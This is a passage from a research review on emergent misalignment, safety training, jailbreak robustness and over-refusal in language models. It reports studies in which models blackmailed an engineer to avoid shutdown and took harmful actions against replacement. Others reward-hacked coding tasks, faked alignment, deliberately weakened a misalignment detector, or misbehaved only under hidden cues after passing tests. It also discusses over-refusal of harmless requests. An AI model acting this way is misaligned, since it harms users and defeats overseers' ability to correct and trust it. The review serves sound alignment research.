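Another limitation is that the measure counts a better-behaved run only if its training loss is lower. The narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found has a higher loss, so the search would have missed it even if one of the schedules had reached it. The result is decent evidence that developers can't avoid emergent misalignment by adjusting the step size. It is much weaker evidence about whether a harmless solution exists, and it provides no direct evidence about preference training, because every run used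 supervised fine-tuning.

### How much depends on the surface of the data?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. After a round of risky advice, 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. At first sight, this looked like a basin around good behaviour, meaning a region that is easy for training to enter and hard for it to leave.

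But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to match, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again, so the apparent resistance had come largely from the length of the answers. They also found that sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

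The first round of risky advice produced emergent misalignment as usual, so these results don't make the effect itself a mirage, despite the paper's title. They mainly undermine claims about how quickly a model recovers and how long the recovery lasts. The study used one model and eight test questions, with 50 replies to each.

The format of the data matters too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote medical advice as code to complete, and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. For the same content, the code format produced on average 52.5% less misalignment. They also found that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts similar to the training data. To measure similarity, they compared the base model's internal activity on the prompts and on the training data before fine-tuning. The distance between the two had an average correlation of −0.73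 with how malicious the replies became. The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best layer.

"Broad" misalignment may therefore spread only to prompts that the base model already represents as similar to the training prompts. General questions look like requests for advice, so training on bad medical advice affects the answers to many of them.

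The two mechanistic accounts also differ on whether there is one broad solution. Li, Dai and colleagues report that the internal directions for misalignment were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of training data share a small set of directions, which the model has before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Both findings could hold if models use different directions within the shared set, but no experiment has tested the two accounts on the same models and data.

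In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the effect is real. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight types of misbehaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out questions from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect.

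They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a single score can't show that two training runs reached the same solution. This is another problem for the search by Zhang and colleagues. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

### Does good conduct spread in the same way?

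If models easily learn broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples, they might also easily learn broad good behaviour from narrow good ones. Anthropic tested something close to this after its Claude 4 models took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Most of the safety data for those models was ordinary chat without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour mainly to the shortage of safety data with tool use, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI in such stories.

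The researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios much like the test, each with a tempting chance to act unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant didn't take it. They then tried transcripts that also included the assistant's reasons, and finally a very different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the test |
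|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Assistant avoids the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant avoids it and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The effects of training on good examples alone hardly spread even to very similar situations, while training on the 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice changed replies on many subjects. But this comparison is not a fair test of whether good behaviour is harder to learn than bad behaviour, because the two datasets differ in how much the model has to change to fit them.

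If the transcripts were the model's own replies with the bad 22% removed, the remaining set would be very close to the model's ordinary replies, with a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.78), or 0.25 nats, for a whole transcript of about 3,000 tokens. Bad medical advice is very unlike an aligned model's usual replies, so each example changes the weights much more. Replies that reason openly about ethics also differ more from what the model usually writes, which may be part of why they worked better.

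The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its *constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The researchers also tried selecting transcripts of avoided temptations using scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but the result was even worse than with the simple filter. They think its scores were a poor guide to what to do in these situations.

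Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models can learn different lessons from the same good examples. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained a liking for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another on documents that explained it by their being American. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

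This is a clear case of underspecification. The cheese data fit both values equally well, and what the model had learned beforehand determined which one it learned from them. This explains the difference without assuming a barrier or sharp minimum.

The same approach was tested on AI agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm. Training began with documents explaining the intended principles, followed by ordinary single-reply conversations. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 conversations, however, this simpler method did as well on Qwen3, so the documents' main benefit may be that they reduce the amount of training data needed.

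The researchers started with five bare rules and added either the reasons behind each rule or a longer list of detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Adding reasons worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more rules.

Anthropic also has early evidence that such gains survive reinforcement learning. Before any chat training, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI behaving well. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and models given this kind of training kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. A much simpler change, adding tool descriptions to the chat tasks used for safety training, substantially reduced misaligned actions by agents,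 even though the tasks didn't need the descriptions. We would expect this if the earlier safety training had not covered agent settings.

These tests still measure behaviour in staged dilemmas, and the training that produced the best results on them did not always produce the best results elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Gillen worried that new training examples can remove a visible fault without removing its cause, and that seems to have happened here. Anthropic could tell only because it had separate audits that the training hadn't targeted. On an older version of those audits, the model trained on advice to users did best.

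## Does a further preference stage make refusals stronger or weaker?

Developers usually follow SFT with preference training, and anyone who adapts an open model can add another stage. Some published comparisons found models much easier to break after such a stage, and others found them much harder to break. The difference most likely comes from the preference data, with pairs that reward general helpfulness tending to weaken refusals and pairs that reward refusing harmful requests tending to strengthen them. But none of these comparisons trained copies of the same model on each kind of data, so this explanation relies on comparing results from different experiments.

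### Comparisons that disagree

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters against 12 kinds of attack. A few developers had released both an SFT version of a model and a version with an added DPO stage. In most cases the DPO version was 10% to 40% easier to break. Their examples are percentage-point differences on single attacks, and the gaps are smaller when averaged over all 12. The DPO models often began by refusing and then complied anyway.

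Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite. Six of their 13 open models were safety-trained with RLHF or DPO, and these were far harder to break than models that had learned to refuse by imitation. Meade et al. also trained the Llama 2 7B base model to imitate the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy looked almost as safe as the original in ordinary tests, but an automated attack broke it quickly while making no early progress against the original.

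*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO with three steering methods, which adjust a model's internal activity as it writes without changing its weights. Each method got the same number of examples from a safety dataset, and DPO was the most robust. The comparison didn't include SFT or RLHF, so it doesn't show that DPO is more robust than either.

The table gives attack success rates, except in the rows for Meade and colleagues, who measured how much an attack raised the rate of harmful replies.

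| Comparison | Models | Preference data | Without the preference stage | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM, 2B | Probably helpfulness | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H2O-Danube, 1.8B | Probably helpfulness | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | H2O-Danube2, 1.8B | Probably helpfulness | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Meade and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | Included safety | Early rise of 40 points or more | No early rise |
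| Meade and colleagues | Sheared-LLaMA, 1.3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Large rise | Similar rise |
| Guan and colleagues | Three models, 1.5B to 14B | Safety | 41.1% | 2.7% |

Only the last two rows come from experiments that controlled the training. Wang and colleagues compared public releases, whose developers may have changed other things between versions, and they call their analysis largely observational. Several of the preference-trained models that Meade and colleagues studied had also been tested extensively by people looking for weaknesses. When Meade and colleagues trained one small model on the same dataset with SFT and then with DPO, DPO gave no advantage. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well.

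### Which replies does the data reward?

Wang and colleagues suggest that preference pairs chosen for general helpfulness make the wording of refusals less probable. The cleanest evidence is the final-window study described earlier, in which Lu and colleagues saw refusals fall after DPO on general preference data.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, added a DPO stage using only safety pairs to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models. These models had already been through SFT and DPO, but the extra stage still cut attack success by 10 to 30 points.

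The simplest mechanism would be a general change in how willing the model is to refuse, whatever the request. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Helpfulness pairs lower the log-odds of refusing by 2 on every prompt, and safety pairs raise them by 2:

| Hypothetical model | Start | After helpfulness pairs | After safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97% | 81% | 99.6% |
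| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 0.7% | 28% |

On this account, a safety stage buys a small gain on harmful requests with a large rise in *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless ones.

Part of what safety training does is make refusal words more likely whatever the prompt. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, trained a model with DPO for helpfulness and then with DPO for safety. They compared the model before and after the safety stage on 500 strings of random tokens, which contain no request. The safety stage had raised the scores of words that open a refusal much more than those of other words, and a weaker KL penalty made the effect larger. The effect remained when they removed nearly 2,000 replies that began with refusal phrases from the training data.

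They then subtracted this average change from the model's scores for the first 20 tokens of each reply. A judge preferred the corrected model's replies to the original SFT model's 67% of the time, up from 59% before the correction, and the corrected model's safety stayed high. So some of the extra tendency to refuse had added very little safety.

A general change can't be the whole effect, though. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO models and the starting models on the same ordinary instructions. Afterwards, both refused almost the same share of harmless requests (17.5% and 16.9%), but attacks succeeded less often on the DPO models. One attack succeeded 43.6% of the time on the DPO models and 73.5% on the starting models, and another succeeded 14.9% and 39.4% of the time. The DPO models had become much less safe, but they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better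 than the starting models did.

Most of the studies cover only one side of the explanation. Lu and colleagues used general pairs, while Guan and colleagues and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used safety pairs. Tran and colleagues kept the two stages separate but ran them one after the other on the same model. The small controlled comparison from Meade and colleagues used a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. A direct test would train one copy of an SFT model on helpfulness pairs, a second on safety pairs, and a third with more SFT on the preferred safety replies. The third copy is needed to tell whether a gain came from the comparisons or simply from more safety data.

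Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through their released stages. These are the shares of final answers that a judge model called unsafe on two sets of harmful requests:

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct version after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
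| Instruct version after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning version after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning version after DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe responses. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The changes on SORRY-Bench were small, but the instruct version's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled between SFT and the end of training. This is good evidence that safety can decline late in training, but it gives little evidence of the cause because the data and the objective changed together at each stage.

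### When safety pairs don't help

Safety data doesn't guarantee stronger refusals. The earlier comparisons showed that the loss (Dr.DPO) and the order of the pairs (the staged curriculum) also make a large difference.

DPO can fit safety pairs almost perfectly without changing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts at DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with one billion parameters, none of which stopped it complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training accuracy was close to 100% and the reward margin reached 1.0, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

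This can happen because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is ten million times more likely to write the harmful reply than the refusal. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 means that training has multiplied the odds of the refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The harmful reply is still about 450 times more likely. Accuracy only counts the pairs that moved in the right direction, so it can reach 100% long before the model refuses anything, and a developer has to read the model's replies to check whether it refuses.

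In a Hausa experiment reported in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained with SFT on safety data refused every harmful test request but also 40.5% of the harmless ones. Adding DPO on pairs where refusal was preferred to compliance cut refusals of harmless requests to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful one. This is hard to explain, because training on such pairs should increase refusals if it has any general effect. The new rate was close to the untuned model's, so DPO may have undone part of what SFT had changed. We also can't tell from this test whether DPO made refusals of harmful requests firmer, because the model already refused all of them before DPO.

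The choice of preference pairs also matters. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with DPO on pairs selected by a standard method scored 100% on the safety test, but its accuracy on harmless requests that look harmful fell as low as 51.8%. Another selection method gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal. A safety score is therefore close to meaningless without an over-refusal score.

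### Reinforcement learning and reasoning about safety

Reinforcement learning can also be the extra stage, and here too the reward seems to matter more than the algorithm. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%. The rate was 10.3% for the model rewarded for following instructions, 35.1% for the one trained on maths and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

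*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with program-checked answers left safety almost unchanged across several models and sizes, while SFT on the same kinds of tasks made models more harmful. This is possibly because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, so the model doesn't need to change as much. But the evidence that safety was unchanged is high p-values, which can also occur when a test is too weak to detect a change. Lu and colleagues found that refusals fell when they used this kind of reinforcement learning on arithmetic.

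*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) develops a method called TARS to compare the algorithms on safety. TARS starts with a light round of SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests before answering, then applies reinforcement learning to 2,000 prompts. The model earns one reward for safe answers to harmful prompts and a separate one for helpful answers to harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts look harmful at first, so the model can't succeed by reacting to alarming words.

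The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with TARS, SFT, a variant of DPO, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. They used the same prompts and about the same computing power for each method, and varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. TARS gave the best combination of safety and willingness to answer harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning on average, but worse on one of the attacks. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the SFT and DPO models, while the models trained with either form of reinforcement learning became safer and refused more as the share rose.

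When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts, the model quickly earned a high reward, stopped reasoning and began to refuse harmless requests too. The earlier analysis of the objective predicts this, because without harmless prompts in training, the model loses no reward by refusing everything.

Reasoning alone doesn't make a model safer. Latif and colleagues found that switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The weights were the same with reasoning on or off, so the gains from TARS must come from what the model learned to reason about.

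Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary either. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a model trained by SFT to check its intended answer for safety. It was more robust on average than another safety-reasoning model trained with DPO, and it handled 95% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests correctly, while the DPO model rejected many of them. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm is better.

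### How evenly do the gains spread?

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested how far a safety stage generalizes. They collected each model's own harmful replies and paired them with safe replies from other models. None of the training topics or attack styles appeared in the test, which covered weapons and illegal substances, non-violent crime, and health.

Attack success fell on all the new material. The differences between topics were fairly small, but those between attack styles were much larger. The styles that still worked best varied between models, even within the same family. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, which cost about $3 in computing for the smallest models and $20 for the largest. Adding more pairs helped more than adding more topics and styles.

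Model family affected safety more than size did. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama models also refused more harmless requests. With 50,000 training examples, the small Llama refused up to 35% of harmless requests on one test and 70% on a harder one, while the large Qwen's refusal rate stayed steady.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise developers not to mix harmless requests into this kind of training, the opposite of the lesson from TARS. Run length may explain the difference. They trained most of their models on only a few thousand pairs, and over-refusal usually became serious beyond that number.

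Guan and colleagues similarly found that DPO on a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime, also improved general safety. Two of the steering methods sometimes made general safety worse when the researchers fitted them to one kind of harm.

Tran and colleagues tested models trained with RLHF and DPO on 68 harmful prompts in each of 66 categories. Overall safety had improved, but most of the models remained weak in a few categories, especially adult content. The original SFT model wasn't especially bad at handling adult content, and the training data on that topic was neither scarce nor unusually poor, so developers could hardly have predicted the weakness from either. The only model that was safe in every category was less helpful than the SFT model.

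The researchers removed 577 pairs, about 2% of the dataset, in which a safety classifier had rated the preferred reply clearly less safe than the rejected one. Models trained on the rest were noticeably safer at the same settings, but each gain in safety still came with about the same loss of helpfulness.

### Telling reduction from relocation

To distinguish weaknesses that survive training from those it creates, researchers can choose a broad set of prompts before training, then compare the old and new models' failure rates, both on average and in each category. If they instead choose only prompts that broke the old model, its failure rate starts at 100% and the new model cannot look worse.

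Let p be a category's failure rate before the new stage, q its rate afterwards and w its share of the prompts. Two sums over the categories then separate the failures that training removed from those it added:

```
removed  =  Σ w · max(p − q, 0)
added    =  Σ w · max(q − p, 0)
```

The fall in the average is the first sum minus the second. Here is an invented example with four equally large categories:

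| Category (invented figures) | Failures before | Failures after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40% | 15% | −25 |
| Cybercrime | 30% | 12% | −18 |
| Dangerous advice | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Privacy | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Average | 25% | 15% | −10 |

Training removed 13.75 percentage points of failures but added 3.75 in another category, offsetting about a quarter of the gain. Whether the new model is safer in practice depends on what people ask it. If 70% of harmful requests concerned privacy and the rest were spread evenly across the other categories, the overall failure rate would rise from 16% to 21%.

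Small categories make this comparison unreliable. With 200 privacy prompts, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 7 points, so a rise of 15 would be convincing. Wang and colleagues used a main test set with five questions in each category, so a single reply can change a category's rate for one attack by 20 points. They sensibly treat their category results as rough trends. Testing many categories also produces false positives. Among 66 categories with no real change, about three would look worse in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so researchers should check any apparent rise on fresh prompts.

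The set should also include harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score. The categories can be kinds of attack too. Wang and colleagues trained three weak models to resist one kind of attack, and average attack success over all 12 kinds fell from 58% to 10%. Success stayed almost the same for an attack that unfolds over several turns. By this test, the training reduced attack success overall but left a large gap that was already there.

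In the Olmo 3 results and the DPO models that Wang and colleagues tested, the later stage mostly weakened refusals on average rather than relocating the weaknesses. For MiniCPM, attack success rose on 11 of the 12 attacks and stayed the same on the other. H2O-Danube2 became easier to break with nine attacks and harder with two.

Finished products can be compared in the same way. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that robustness rose and then fell across successive Claude releases, unevenly across harm categories. However, the model that generated the attacks also changed before the last round.

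## Does later safety training remove misbehaviour or confine it to some contexts?

Comparing failure rates by category can show whether a training stage removed weaknesses or moved them, but only if the tests cover the contexts where the model misbehaves. Models easily learn broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples, which is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that after three common remedies for it, models could pass tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained certain cues. They call misbehaviour that appears only with such cues *conditional misalignment*. The remedies usually removed some of the misbehaviour, but models still misbehaved in anywhere from a few answers in a thousand to nearly every answer, depending on the remedy and the cue.

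### Chat training after cheating on code

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in conditions closer to those of commercial training. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model on synthetic documents about them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a selection of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned *reward hacking*, or collecting the reward without doing the task as intended.

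The model began to misbehave in other ways at the same point in training. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that quotes the researchers at length, it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

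The researchers then gave the model RLHF safety training on ordinary chat prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. Because 70% is the highest figure among the agent tests, the amount that typically remained may have been smaller. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this pattern *context-dependent misalignment*.

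The earlier two-feature example, in which training only on chat prompts left harmful actions through tools uncorrected, predicts this result. Using more varied prompts in the RLHF stage did reduce the problem. Changing the prompts changes the objective, so this improvement suggests that the chat data covered too few situations, not that the optimiser failed to find a good solution to the original objective.

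Varied prompts may have helped by teaching the model a general lesson, or only by including tasks similar to the tests, so it is less clear how far the benefit extends. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* takes the second view. It argues that teaching good behaviour on some tasks fixes the model's behaviour only on those tasks, so a developer would have to cover everything the model might be used for.

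Closing the loopholes in the coding tasks reduced the misbehaviour, but removing the examples of cheating from the training data did not. When cheating worked only half the time, the harmful effect was roughly half as large.

### Does learning to cheat always have this effect?

Anthropic's models and coding tasks are private, so other researchers have had to rebuild the experiment with open ones. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. They built coding tasks with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When the models had instead learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents,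 only the Olmo models started cheating.

The cheating was consistent, but the wider misbehaviour was not. The group used six tests adapted from the original experiment and averaged the results into one score. These are the four runs in which models learned to cheat from the documents:

| Model and run | Average over six tests | "Frame colleague" test alone | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
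| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65.0% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39.0% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 3.8% |

One test accounted for most of the score in three of the four runs, and its result varied a lot between runs of the same model. The 7-billion-parameter model also became slightly worse when it had the same training with the loopholes closed, so we can't attribute all of its score to cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from reading about cheating.

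Golechha and colleagues did not add safety training after the coding tasks, so their results are evidence about whether cheating leads to broad misbehaviour, but not about whether later chat training confines that misbehaviour to agent work.

A further experiment found almost no broad misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. The training used no documents about cheating, and the models discovered the loopholes themselves. Both models came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But their misbehaviour scores stayed near zero on the six tests from the Anthropic experiment, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training as well.

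Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke misbehaviour by telling a model during training that cheating was evil and forbidden. The model cheated less for a while, then resumed, and its scores on the other tests did not change.

The missing documents are a more plausible cause of the difference than the choice of models. The choice of models can't fully explain it, because both models developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples with SFT. Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one trait and to associate that trait with a malicious character. Without them, the models may have learned the tricks separately. Yudelson and Ivanov also warn that their training may have been too weak, since Kimi was hard to train and nearly all the tasks involved software.

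### What happens when good examples dilute the bad ones?

Dubiński and colleagues used simpler training and more controls, and found independent evidence that a model can behave well in one context and be broadly misaligned in another.

For their main test of dilution, they mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They trained at least three models for each mixture. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and had judge models score the answers. They asked each question 100 times on its own, and 100 times with an instruction to put the answer into a code template. The instruction resembled the format of the insecure code but asked for nothing harmful.

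| Model | Insecure code in the training mixture | Misaligned answers, question alone | Misaligned answers, with code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions when its training data included just one good conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code. But when the prompt asked for answers in the template format, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. Even models trained on mixtures with only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers in this format.

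The good conversations differed from the insecure code in both subject and format, so a model could easily learn to tell them apart. To test whether a finer distinction would also work as a cue, Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when those questions were changed to mention fishing or the sea. Its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time when it was asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the question was about boredom on a fishing trip. These rates are low, but neither question has anything to do with recipes.

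Dilution works this way because distinguishing the two kinds of data lowers the training loss. Suppose 20% of the examples are bad and all of them have a format that the good ones never have. If the model ignores the format, the best it can do is to give bad behaviour a probability of 20% everywhere. Its average loss from not knowing which kind of example comes next is

```
−( 0.2 · ln 0.2  +  0.8 · ln 0.8 )  ≈  0.50
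```

A model that uses the format as a cue can bring this close to zero. Conditional misbehaviour is therefore the better solution to the mixed objective, and a more thorough optimiser would find it more reliably. It is hard to call this outcome a poor local optimum, because it fits the training data.

### What happens when good examples come afterwards?

Developers who discover a problem usually can't undo the earlier training, so they add another training stage. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this situation by training GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the code template 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

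Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers given with the template. Without the template, about one answer showed misbehaviour, and none from the original GPT-4o did. The ten answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the remaining misbehaviour is probably real, but this experiment is better evidence that later training *removes* misbehaviour than the paper's emphasis suggests.

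It also suggests that the order of the data matters a lot. The original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so with 10,000 good conversations after it, insecure code makes up about 38% of the total. Models trained on mixtures with 20% to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% to 25% of the time with the template. The rate was more than fifty times lower when the good examples came last, but this comparison is rough because the runs also differed in length and amount of data.

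A model with two weights shows why order could have this effect. Let c be 1 when the prompt contains the cue and 0 when it doesn't, and let the log-odds of misbehaviour be

```
a + b·c
```

The weight *a* is a general tendency to misbehave, and *b* is an extra tendency when the cue is present. Suppose a starts at −5 and b at 0. Every bad example contains the cue, so it pushes a and b up equally. Good examples don't contain it, so they push only a, downwards. If training on bad examples continues until the log-odds with the cue reach 3, the possible results are:

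| Training in the toy model | a | b | Misbehaviour without the cue | Misbehaviour with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Bad examples only | −1 | 4 | 27% | 95% |
| Bad and good examples mixed | −5 | 8 | 0.7% | 95% |
| Bad examples, then many good ones | −9 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

In the mixture, the bad examples are still present, so b grows to offset any reduction the good examples make in a. When the good examples come last, no bad examples counteract them, and lowering a reduces misbehaviour in both contexts. But b never changes, so the odds of misbehaviour stay about 55 times higher with the cue than without it. The good examples also have less effect as misbehaviour without the cue becomes rare, so the remaining misbehaviour with the cue shrinks very slowly.

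Dubiński and colleagues suggest the same split between a general and a conditional component, though they don't write it as an equation. The toy model doesn't explain why insecure code affects answers on other subjects, and a real model has many possible cues. But the toy model does show why later training can remove most of the misbehaviour and still leave a large *relative* difference between contexts.

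Later training was much less successful in Anthropic's experiment, where up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained. Agent work differs from chat in far more ways than a code template does, so less of what the model learned in chat may have carried over. The training methods and models also differed, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

### Why does inoculation prompting leave a trigger?

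A different remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the prompt and keeps the bad examples. During training, developers add an instruction that asks the model for the unwanted behaviour or tells it that the behaviour is acceptable. They remove the instruction when people use the model. In the Anthropic experiment, developers told the model during training that reward hacking was fine.

The method relies on the instruction accounting for the bad behaviour, so that training changes the model's general character less. In the toy model, suppose the instruction is the cue and already makes the behaviour fairly likely, with log-odds of 1 before training. Raising the log-odds to 3 then requires a change of only 2, shared between a and b. The general tendency a rises from −5 to −4, and misbehaviour without the instruction reaches 1.8%, compared with 27% when the cue did not make the behaviour more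 likely before training. Misbehaviour with the instruction is still 95%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation, which Anthropic has started using in training its Claude models, cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests without the inoculation prompt. The figure therefore measures the reduction in ordinary contexts, not under prompts like the one used in training.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as malicious. Afterwards, the model behaved well without any instruction, but up to 31% of its answers were misaligned under some instructions that differed from the training one. Innocent instructions, such as a request to be direct and honest, also brought out misbehaviour, though they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

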